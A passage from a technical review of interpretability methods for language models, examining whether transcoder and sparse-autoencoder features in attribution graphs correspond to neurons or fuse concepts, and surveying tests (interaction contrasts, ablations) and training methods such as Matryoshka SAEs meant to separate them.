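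Larger models might have individual neurons for the word pairs. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each MLP layer is divided into many small networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This gives it far more neurons per layer, and in a fifth of cases the text that most activated the chosen neuron contained the pair.

### Three signs that the other features are arbitrary

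Shabalin and Piotrowski give three reasons to doubt that features without a matching neuron reflect the model's own computation.

They first compared Jacobians, the tables of how each output responds to small changes in each input. Adding such a comparison to the training loss removed the datapoint feature from the absolute-value transcoder. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone match the MLP's Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder does, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, while all the other features together reach about 0.05. Neuron features also score higher individually when averaged over the tokens where each is active, so their advantage doesn't come only from firing more often.

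This is good evidence that the other features don't respond to changes as the layer does. But a feature that correctly summarised several neurons would also do badly on this measure. Suppose K equally active neurons have unrelated input and output directions, and one feature replaces them by reading the sum of their inputs and writing the sum of their outputs. Its output can be exactly right, but a change in any one neuron's input moves all K outputs together. Its Jacobian then has a similarity of 1/√K with that of the K neurons, which is 0.58 for three neurons (the case of the datapoint feature), 0.5 for four and 0.35 for eight. These numbers aren't comparable with the measured 0.05, which is for the whole layer, including thousands of other neurons. But they show that a feature with a poor match may summarise several neurons inaccurately rather than correspond to nothing.

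The second comparison is between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features appeared in both runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski made the same comparison with transcoders, counting a feature as stable if the other run had one with a similar encoder and decoder. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 were stable, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Widening the dictionary to a million features raised the stable count only to 22,000, close to the 20,480 units that the layer's neurons provide.

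Those transcoders were TopK designs, which keep a fixed number of features active per token. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features gave a quite different result. It had 67,000 stable features, but only 13,000 of its features matched a neuron, so at least four fifths of the stable features had no matching neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they can't explain these unmatched stable features. The features undercut the claim in the paper's abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

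Feature stability also generally rises with the amount of training data, at least in SAEs, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). After a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active per token and 56% when 128 were, but almost none were stable when 256 were active. The TopK transcoders for Gemma were trained on about half as many tokens.

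Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the unstable features of SAEs matter little individually, but that together they span low-dimensional spaces that recur from run to run. Each run divides up the same space differently. This could also happen with fused nodes. In the coloured-shapes example, one run might learn "red" and "square" while another learned "red square" and "red circle". Both runs would capture the same plane of colours and shapes, but the nodes in a diagram would depend on the seed.

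The third sign is that some features move little during training. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the encoders of neuron features ended up roughly at right angles to their random starting directions, as expected if training determined them. The encoders of the other features kept a median similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, and many kept more than 0.8, whereas two random directions in this model have a similarity of about 0.02. An edge in an attribution graph depends on the target feature's encoder, so the edges into a feature that stayed close to its starting direction depend partly on random initialization.

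This also depends on the transcoder's design. In the one JumpReLU run where the researchers had saved the starting weights, the directions of most active features changed a lot during training, including those of features that match no neuron. The researchers also tried starting a TopK transcoder's encoders on neuron directions. This raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, with only slightly worse reconstruction. Very different dictionaries can therefore fit the same layer, and a feature that is close to a neuron after this kind of training may be close mainly because it started there.

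### "Red" from several neurons

Features without a matching neuron are still related to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how often a feature's closest neuron was among the 128 most active units when the feature fired. In the Gemma Scope transcoder, it was among them 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance, and at least one of the next three closest neurons was among them 75% of the time. Neuron features make up too little of the dictionary to explain such high figures.

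One prompt shows what such a feature might be doing. Given "Translation of the word", followed by the Russian for "red", Gemma 3 4B predicts "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on the Russian word, and none of them is a neuron for red:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red", but also to "transparent" and words about visibility.
- Neuron 7405 responds to many colours and to the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 responds to pieces of text that sound alike, such as "ted", "teddy" and "red".

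"Red" is the obvious fit for all three. One of the researchers' TopK transcoders has two features whose top texts contain only "red" and which align only weakly with any neuron. The decoder of one feature is approximately 0.68 times the output direction of neuron 5039 plus 0.38 times that of neuron 7405, with small amounts of two others. This mixture has a similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone.

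The "red" feature combines three neurons to separate concepts. Neuron 5039 mixes "red" with "transparent", and the colour neuron resolves the ambiguity. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so a later layer could read this combination as easily as a single neuron. If it does, "red" is a better node than any of the three neurons, and drawing them separately would make the circuit look more complicated than it is. The same could be true of "social security".

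The evidence for that is weak, however. It comes from one word, and the Gemma Scope transcoder's pruned graph for the same prompt contains only neuron features at this layer, including one with the same mixture of "red" and "transparent". Ablations show that neurons 5039 and 7405 matter for the prediction, but they don't show that any later unit takes their sum as input.

Shabalin and Piotrowski revisit 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers found essential for addition. In the larger of two open transcoders, 87 features write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 have decoders close to one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 are only loosely aligned. Removing all 87 features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

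Removing only the 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, so the paper treats the 24 as artefacts of training. That conclusion doesn't fit the results well, because removing the 24 along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points. Accuracy can drop sharply once a signal becomes weak enough, so the 24 may contribute only a little, but they seem to carry part of the signal that the model uses to add.

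### Circuits made of neurons

If so many of the useful features are copies of neurons, researchers could skip the transcoder and use neurons as the nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on the verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which is computed after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Earlier comparisons had used these output coordinates, and Arora, Wu and colleagues found that this was the main reason Marks and colleagues' neuron circuits were so much larger than their feature circuits.

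A better way of scoring nodes closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which freezes the attention pattern, the normalisation and the nonlinear part of each gate, and needs only one gradient pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four agreement tasks. These circuits are as sparse as those built from SAE features and have no reconstruction error.

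Neuron graphs still don't show interactions in their edges. A gated neuron multiplies two sums, g and u, so if g is 2 and u is 3, the frozen version outputs 6. Gradient times input gives each factor a credit of 6, for a total of 12, so RelP halves each credit to 3. The credits now add up to the output, but the edges again look like those of a sum, even though removing either factor would lower the output from 6 to 0.

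Neurons do better than transcoders on some measures of replacement and worse on others. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained one linear map to correct the layer's output. This model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was much higher. They infer that some of what transcoders learn doesn't affect behaviour. But they also trained the map to match the original's predictions, and the transcoders had no such training. Gemma Scope transcoders had a better replacement score than neurons at the sparsity researchers normally use, but TopK transcoders did not.

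The strongest argument for transcoders is that their nodes are easier for people to interpret. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe every node in a graph and group the nodes into supernodes. They tested the method on 100 prompts for Gemma 2 2B of the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model is supposed to pass through an intermediate concept such as Texas. With transcoder features, the method found a supernode for the intermediate concept in 97 of the 100 graphs. Switching these supernodes off tended to lower the probability of the right answer, and doubling them tended to raise it.

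When they repeated the procedure with neurons, GPT-5 mini could place only 21.6% of the neurons in a group, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. Unlike the transcoder features, the neurons have no "Vermont" supernode in the graph for Burlington and no Philadelphia or New Jersey supernodes in the graph for Wilmington, Delaware.

The percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat. Patel and colleagues kept about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 features, so that the number of grouped nodes would be similar. The graphs averaged 32.1 grouped neurons and 26.8 grouped features. Many of the ungrouped neurons presumably had less influence. Patel and colleagues also don't report how often the intermediate concept was missing from the neuron graphs, so the Vermont example could be an exception.

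Arora and colleagues did find such concepts among neurons, though in a larger model. For the Dallas question, their circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. Two of these form a "Texas" group, and suppressing it made the model name the capitals of other states. The group names are only approximate, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

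Nodes that are easy to group are not necessarily the model's steps. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts, and only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes were named after a mechanism of arithmetic. Most were named after digits and other symbols in the prompt. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, a language model given a supernode's description could pick out the member feature from ten candidates 87% of the time. A "social security" feature would also do well on this test because its label is obvious, regardless of whether the model or the transcoder combines the two words.

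## Tests for fused nodes and ways of training that separate them

A graph with clear labels can still have the wrong steps. The usual check is to change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph's predictions. This can reveal wrong connections, but it often misses fused nodes.

### What perturbation checks can detect

Ameisen and colleagues ran two broad checks. In the first, influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features, averaged over 20 prompts. Few pairs of features had a high score and no measured effect, or a low score and a large effect. The influence scores have no sign, so the comparison wouldn't reveal cases where the graph shows one feature exciting another that it actually suppresses.

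The second check compared how the local replacement model and the original responded to perturbations. One layer after a perturbation, their responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, which is the error expected at that similarity if the vectors have equal length (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4). The responses diverged considerably over further layers, more in size than in direction, and the largest dictionaries did slightly worse. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities to CLTs, although the two can produce quite different graphs.

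These results are decent evidence about which features affect which. But a fused node can pass the first check more easily than the correct nodes. Influence scores divide a unit's input into shares that sum to 100%, both for the AND unit from the coloured-shapes example, ReLU(red + square − 1), and for a unit that adds red and square.

| Unit | Nodes in the graph | Predicted share per node | Measured drop when one node is removed |
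|---|---|---|---|
| AND | "red square" | 100% | 100% |
| AND | "red", "square" | 50% | 100% |
| Sum | "red square" | 100% | 100% |
| Sum | "red", "square" | 50% | 50% |

The fused graph predicts the drop perfectly for both units, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. The factored graph has the right nodes but underestimates each node's effect on the AND unit. A high correlation between influence and ablation effects is therefore no evidence against fused nodes.

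Ameisen and colleagues usually tested specific explanations by perturbing whole supernodes, which makes it even harder to tell a fused feature from two separate ones. Suppose one dictionary has a "red square" feature, while another has "red" and "square" features that a researcher merges into a supernode. Removing the fused feature subtracts √2 × (r + s)/√2 = r + s from the model's activations, and removing the supernode also subtracts r + s. The original model therefore responds identically, so the experiment gives no evidence for one dictionary over the other.

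They call this validation "very coarse". They typically checked only the direction of the effects, and after trying a range of layers, they used the one where the perturbation had the largest effect. Their graphs make much finer predictions, in principle about the effect of any one feature at any layer on any other.

### Faithfulness scores that favour the worse circuit

A faithfulness score depends on replacing the activity outside a circuit, and it can rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this on four tasks in pretrained language models in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* Their score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts, or a valid year in the greater-than task.

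They compared pairs of circuits found by the same automatic search method. When they replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts, the circuit with worse answers got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The loss was usually small, averaging 0.9 to 2 percentage points in the misranked pairs. When they used average activity instead, as Marks and colleagues did for the agreement circuits, the worse circuit got the better score in 18.8% to 46.2% of pairs.

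Some disagreement is to be expected, because a small change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied. Geng and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to the replaced activity, which gives the remaining parts of the circuit inputs they wouldn't receive in the intact model. A circuit can therefore score well because it handles those inputs well.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that the score ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. Restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits corrected the ranking in 96 pairs on both sets. Because they tried up to 50 combinations of signals per pair, the result shows that the altered inputs contribute to the errors, but not that restoring any particular signals would fix them.

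Geng and colleagues studied circuits made of attention heads and connections between model components, so the rates could differ for circuits of SAE features. They also judged which circuit was better by answers alone. A circuit with a fused node could score higher on both faithfulness and answers and still be missing a step.

### Why researchers group "during" features by hand

Many features late in a model promote a particular next word. Researchers would like a diagram to have a single node for "say 'during'", but in the "during" test, every such feature Ameisen and colleagues found was active on only some of the twelve prompts.

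They suggest that each feature may represent a different kind of context that leads to the word. For example, one might promote "during" in accounts of wars and another in descriptions of medical procedures. These features would be fused nodes, since each is active only when the word and its context occur together.

The test doesn't show whether the model itself has a general "say 'during'" direction. The model might produce the word by a different mechanism in each context, in which case the separate features would be accurate. But the features became less general as the dictionary grew, which suggests that their boundaries come at least partly from the dictionary.

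Researchers merge related features into a supernode. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to "Digital", each to different contexts or capitalisation of the word. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the three features share a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed. They also put some polysemantic features in supernodes if one of the features' meanings was relevant. For example, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

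Grouping the "during" features gives the diagram a node for the word, but it can also hide the role of context. An edge into a supernode is a weighted average of the edges into its members. If only one of four equally weighted members receives input from "medical procedure", the edge from that concept to the supernode is a quarter as large as the edge to that member. The label "say 'during'" then omits the context and the possibility that the model combined it with something else. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping probably loses information. Grouping also makes circuits hard to compare across prompts, because different members of the group may be active on each.

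### A two-by-two test

One of their experiments comes close to separating two concepts. The model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" supernode or the "sport" supernode strongly affected the answer but had little effect on the other supernode. This supports the view that the two supernodes influence the answer through parallel paths. Determining whether their effects add or interact also requires suppressing both at once.

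A fuller test uses four kinds of prompt, which could name either Michael Jordan or an invented person and ask about either a sport or a birthplace. On each prompt, a researcher records the activation of the suspected fused node, the model's own activation vector at that layer, and the value of a later unit or logit. The researcher then calculates the interaction contrast across the four kinds of prompt for each of these three measurements.

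With coloured shapes, the contrasts are:

| What is recorded | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red square" feature | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| The model's activation vector | r + s | r + c | b + s | b + c | 0 |
| Unit A, 2 × red | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B, ReLU(red + square − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The feature has a contrast of 1.41, but the vector it describes has a contrast of zero, so the model hasn't yet combined colour with shape. Unit A also has a contrast of zero, so a diagram that shows it responding to "red square" contains a false interaction. Unit B has a contrast of 1, which means the model combines the concepts after this layer, a step the diagram doesn't show.

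If the vector itself had a contrast along the feature's decoder direction, the model would already have combined the concepts, and a "red square" node could be accurate. For a transcoder feature, one can compare the MLP's input with its output. If the contrast appears only in the output, this MLP layer combined the concepts. A CLT feature may also write to later layers, so testing it also requires the inter-layer ablation from the Boolean network.

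In a language model, the contrast will rarely be exactly zero. Normalisation and attention mix everything slightly, and changing a name also changes the number of tokens and how familiar the name is. A researcher would need many wordings of each prompt and some estimate of how large a contrast arises by chance. It also makes sense to measure the contrast along the directions that the later unit reads, since a combination along other directions wouldn't affect that unit.

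These recordings still don't show that the later unit uses either concept at this layer. To test that, one can run the original model on the prompt with both concepts and replace each concept separately, then both together. To replace red with blue, one adds the average activation on "blue" prompts minus the average on "red" prompts, which is b − r in the example. This lowers unit A from 2 to 0 and unit B from 1 to 0. Replacing square with circle leaves A at 2 but lowers B to 0. Replacing both lowers both units to 0, so the contrasts are again 0 for A and 1 for B.

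This vector comes from the model's activations rather than from a dictionary feature, because a dictionary with only a "red square" feature can't be used to remove red and keep square. The replacement should be made at full strength but no further, since reversing a feature can switch off units that need only one of their inputs.

### Published factorial experiments

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) reports the closest published experiment that uses the statistics of a two-by-two design. Claflin hypothesizes that a model's activations encode which concepts are present and, separately, how they combine. The experiment used layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B and an SAE with 50,000 features. Claflin trained a second network to predict the SAE's reconstruction errors from its features and from products of pairs of features. Another SAE then divided this network's internal activity into 7,500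 "integration features".

Each prompt was either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral, giving four groups. Integration feature 4022 differed most across these groups (F = 26.72, p = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹). The difference remains statistically significant after correcting for 7,500 candidates, but it could come from formality or emotion alone. Claflin then fixed the feature at several strengths and measured changes in the logits of four groups of words, such as "therefore" (formal, neutral) and "totally" (casual, emotional). These changes showed an interaction between formality and emotion (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). Neither a control feature nor the part of the network without products showed this pattern.

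The statistical interaction doesn't establish that the model combines formality with emotion. The second factorial design applies to the output words, while the intervention changes only one feature. Suppose a feature raises the logits of "totally", "literally" and "absolutely" by 1 and leaves the other three word groups unchanged. The contrast across the groups is then 1, but an ordinary feature for emphatic slang would have the same effect. To test for a combining step, Claflin would have had to remove formality and emotion from the model separately and together. The p-value of 0.027 is also fairly weak evidence for a single selected feature.

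Birardi and Paulo (2026) changed several concepts separately and together in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They started from prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model wrote four or five related prompts, and fixed rules grouped the graph's features by when they were active on those prompts. This produced supernodes for the city, the state and the capital.

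To redirect an answer, they suppressed the supernodes for one example and amplified those for another. For each pair of examples, they tried the city, state and capital supernodes one at a time, two at a time and all together. They ran 44,596 interventions in Gemma 2 2B with a CLT, and let the attention patterns change freely.

| Question | Pairs of examples | Redirected with supernodes | Redirected with random features |
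|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The success rates for both the supernodes and the random controls use the best of the seven combinations for each pair, so this choice doesn't explain the difference. The supernodes' success also depends on more than how influential their features are. When Birardi and Paulo chose features by influence alone and matched the total, they redirected only 4.2% of the answers about capitals and 4.4% of those about authors.

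Changing all three concepts was the best option for only 15% of the pairs of states. Across the four types of question, leaving out the first concept, such as the city, raised the success rate by 14 to 33 percentage points compared with changing all three. The concepts' features could be interacting, but the first concept's features might also have an unhelpful effect of their own, or the combined change might be too strong.

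With the unmodified prompt, the seven combinations form a complete design for three concepts, so the data could be used to calculate interaction contrasts. Birardi and Paulo instead report which combination works best. They also adjusted the strength of the intervention when it failed, but a contrast is only meaningful if the strengths match. City, state and capital are also successive steps in one chain, so an interaction between them would not necessarily mean that the model had combined two independent concepts.

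The supernodes could still contain fused features. In the Dallas graph, the automatic method grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, while a human-labelled version had 21 features in five. When the researchers tried to redirect the answers to questions about the other 49 states to Austin, the automatic groups worked for 40 states and the human ones for 38. Success is therefore weak evidence about exactly which features belong in a group. Birardi and Paulo suggest future tests with near-miss prompts, which change a single concept that the model might confuse. Such prompts would also help show whether a "Texas" feature responds to Texas in general or only in questions about capitals.

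### Splitting the features of a finished dictionary

Jacobian matching and separate decoder norms change a transcoder's training loss. A meta-SAE is trained on the decoder directions of an already trained SAE, and can be used to try to split that SAE's features without changing its dictionary. If "red square" has the direction (r + s)/√2, a meta-SAE may rewrite it as a sum of "red" (r) and "square" (s).

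Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 parts on the GPT-2 dictionary that contains the "Einstein" feature. Some of the resulting splits are intuitive, such as "Android operating system" into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Others depend on spelling. One part of the "rugby" feature, for instance, represents words starting with R.

To test the labels, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to. It was right 73% of the time on 1,000 features, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resemble features in smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. When they replaced the parts' directions with the closest ones from a smaller SAE, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. This supports the idea that larger SAEs fuse features that smaller ones keep separate.

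In a circuit diagram, a meta-SAE could divide the edges leaving a fused node. The edge from "red square" to unit A is 2, and splitting the decoder correctly gives 2 from red and 0 from square. For unit B, it correctly gives 1 from each, before B's threshold is applied. But if the meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in decoder directions, nearly half of what a real feature writes would be unlabeled. The incoming edges would still lead to a single encoder that requires both red and square.

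The decoder direction doesn't show which steps the model takes, so a meta-SAE would split "red square" in the same way even if the model used it as a unit. Leask and colleagues didn't test whether the split features give more accurate circuits, and they doubt that any one dictionary has the right units for every purpose.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent fusion during training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the features and require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself. A somewhat larger part has to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The reconstruction loss is

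Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the sum covers several values of m.

Suppose there are five colours and three shapes, and the smallest part of the dictionary has eight features. One feature for each colour and one for each shape can reconstruct all 15 objects exactly, whereas eight features for colour-shape pairs can reconstruct only eight exactly, so separate features have the advantage. A later "red square" feature could make the full dictionary sparser only if "red" and "square" switched off for red squares, but they must stay on for the smallest part to reconstruct those objects.

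This protection depends on the sizes of the parts. If the smallest part had room for 15 features, it could learn every pair, and the usual sparsity incentive would return. One version of the method draws new sizes at random for each training batch, so no single size determines the result.

In a toy network with a known hierarchy of features, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost perfectly. In an ordinary SAE, general features switched off when more specific ones were active. This is good evidence on feature absorption but is less informative about fusion, because the toy features were nested, like "punctuation mark" and "comma", rather than independent, like colour and shape.

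Bussmann and colleagues tested for fusion by measuring how closely each feature's decoder direction matched that of its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. "Red square" and "red circle" features have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both include red, while separate "red" and "square" features have a similarity of zero. In Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features active per token, the Matryoshka SAE had lower similarity and less absorption than ordinary designs. It was better at detecting and erasing chosen concepts, but its reconstruction was slightly less accurate.

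Lower similarity doesn't necessarily mean fewer fused nodes. A "social security" feature would have a low score if no other feature included "social" or "security". In Shabalin and Piotrowski's word-pair test, the Matryoshka transcoder for Qwen 3 4B had far more features whose strongest example contained the pair than the ordinary transcoder did. Matryoshka training may preserve general features but still allow fused ones.

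*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges that features can remain composed or redundant after Matryoshka training. Its method trains a dictionary, keeps the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's next-word predictions, and then trains a new dictionary with their encoder directions fixed. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 features remained. This selection can keep fused features, because they can affect the model's predictions as much as separate ones.

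The evaluations in both papers test dictionaries rather than circuits, so they don't show that Matryoshka features put the steps in the right place. Researchers could test this by training ordinary and Matryoshka transcoders on a network that keeps colour and shape separate, then comparing their graphs with the known circuit.

### Limiting connections between features

Another approach is to reward simple connections as well as sparse activity. In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, a researcher trained CLTs whose features could take input from only a limited set of earlier features. A learned mask set all the other virtual weights to zero on every prompt. The dictionaries included SAEs for the attention layers, but the attention patterns still came from the original model.

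Penalising connections could favour the features that later parts of the model use. With three shapes, a later unit that responds to anything red needs one connection to a "red" feature, but three if the dictionary has only colour-shape pairs. A unit that stores a fact about red squares needs one connection to a "red square" feature, but two if colour and shape have separate features. The penalty therefore favours separate colour features when many later units depend on colour alone.

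The incentive can also favor fused features. If unit B is the only one that uses "red" and "square", a fused "red square" feature gives B one incoming connection instead of two. The penalty is then lower when the AND moves into the earlier feature, which hides the step where B computes it.

The experiment didn't test either prediction. Reconstruction error fell as the researcher allowed more connections, but it remained high, and many features never activated. Such dead features were also common in ordinary dictionaries trained with the same code, so sparse connections weren't the only cause. In the run the researcher examined closely, features had a median of about 100 connections. Many features and connections made sense, but the researcher doubted that they offered much more insight than the largest weights in an ordinary dictionary.

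Some features were also too specific. A later feature that depends on animals might need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and many others, because the dictionary had no "animal" feature. The researcher suggested adding Matryoshka training to reduce this. The results don't include a comparison with a known circuit, so it is unclear whether sparser connections are more accurate.

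### Adding units for interactions

An SAE reconstruction is a sum of features, so it has no separate place for an effect that occurs only when two concepts are both present. It has to put that effect into a feature of its own or leave it in the error. Claflin's network for predicting SAE errors provides a third option. It gives each feature i a learned vector v_i and computes

½[(Σ v_i f_i)² − Σ (v_i f_i)²]

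where f_i is the feature's activation and the squares apply to each entry of the vectors. If only "red" and "square" are active, this equals v_red × v_square × f_red × f_square. It is zero when either one is absent, so the dictionary can represent an interaction and still keep the two features separate.

Claflin also trained the SAE together with these product terms and an additional linear component. Reconstruction error fell 41.3%, from 0.275 to 0.162. The error in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its activations, measured by KL divergence, fell by about half.

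The linear component accounts for most of this improvement. It alone reduced the prediction error by 50.9%, and adding the products, which represent interactions, raised the reduction only to 51.9%. The products alone reduced the error by 8.6%, so they capture something useful, but most of it overlaps with what the linear component captures. The added components also make up about a third of the network's parameters, so some of the gain may come from the extra capacity.

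The SAE keeps 1,024 features active per token, several times as many as the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues. That should weaken the incentive to fuse concepts, but it would make a graph much harder to read. The integration features are also hard to label. The texts that activated them most pointed to words such as "that" or to closing brackets, even when the features measurably affected the output. Claflin didn't build a circuit from them, so there is no evidence yet that their products correspond to steps where the model combines two concepts.
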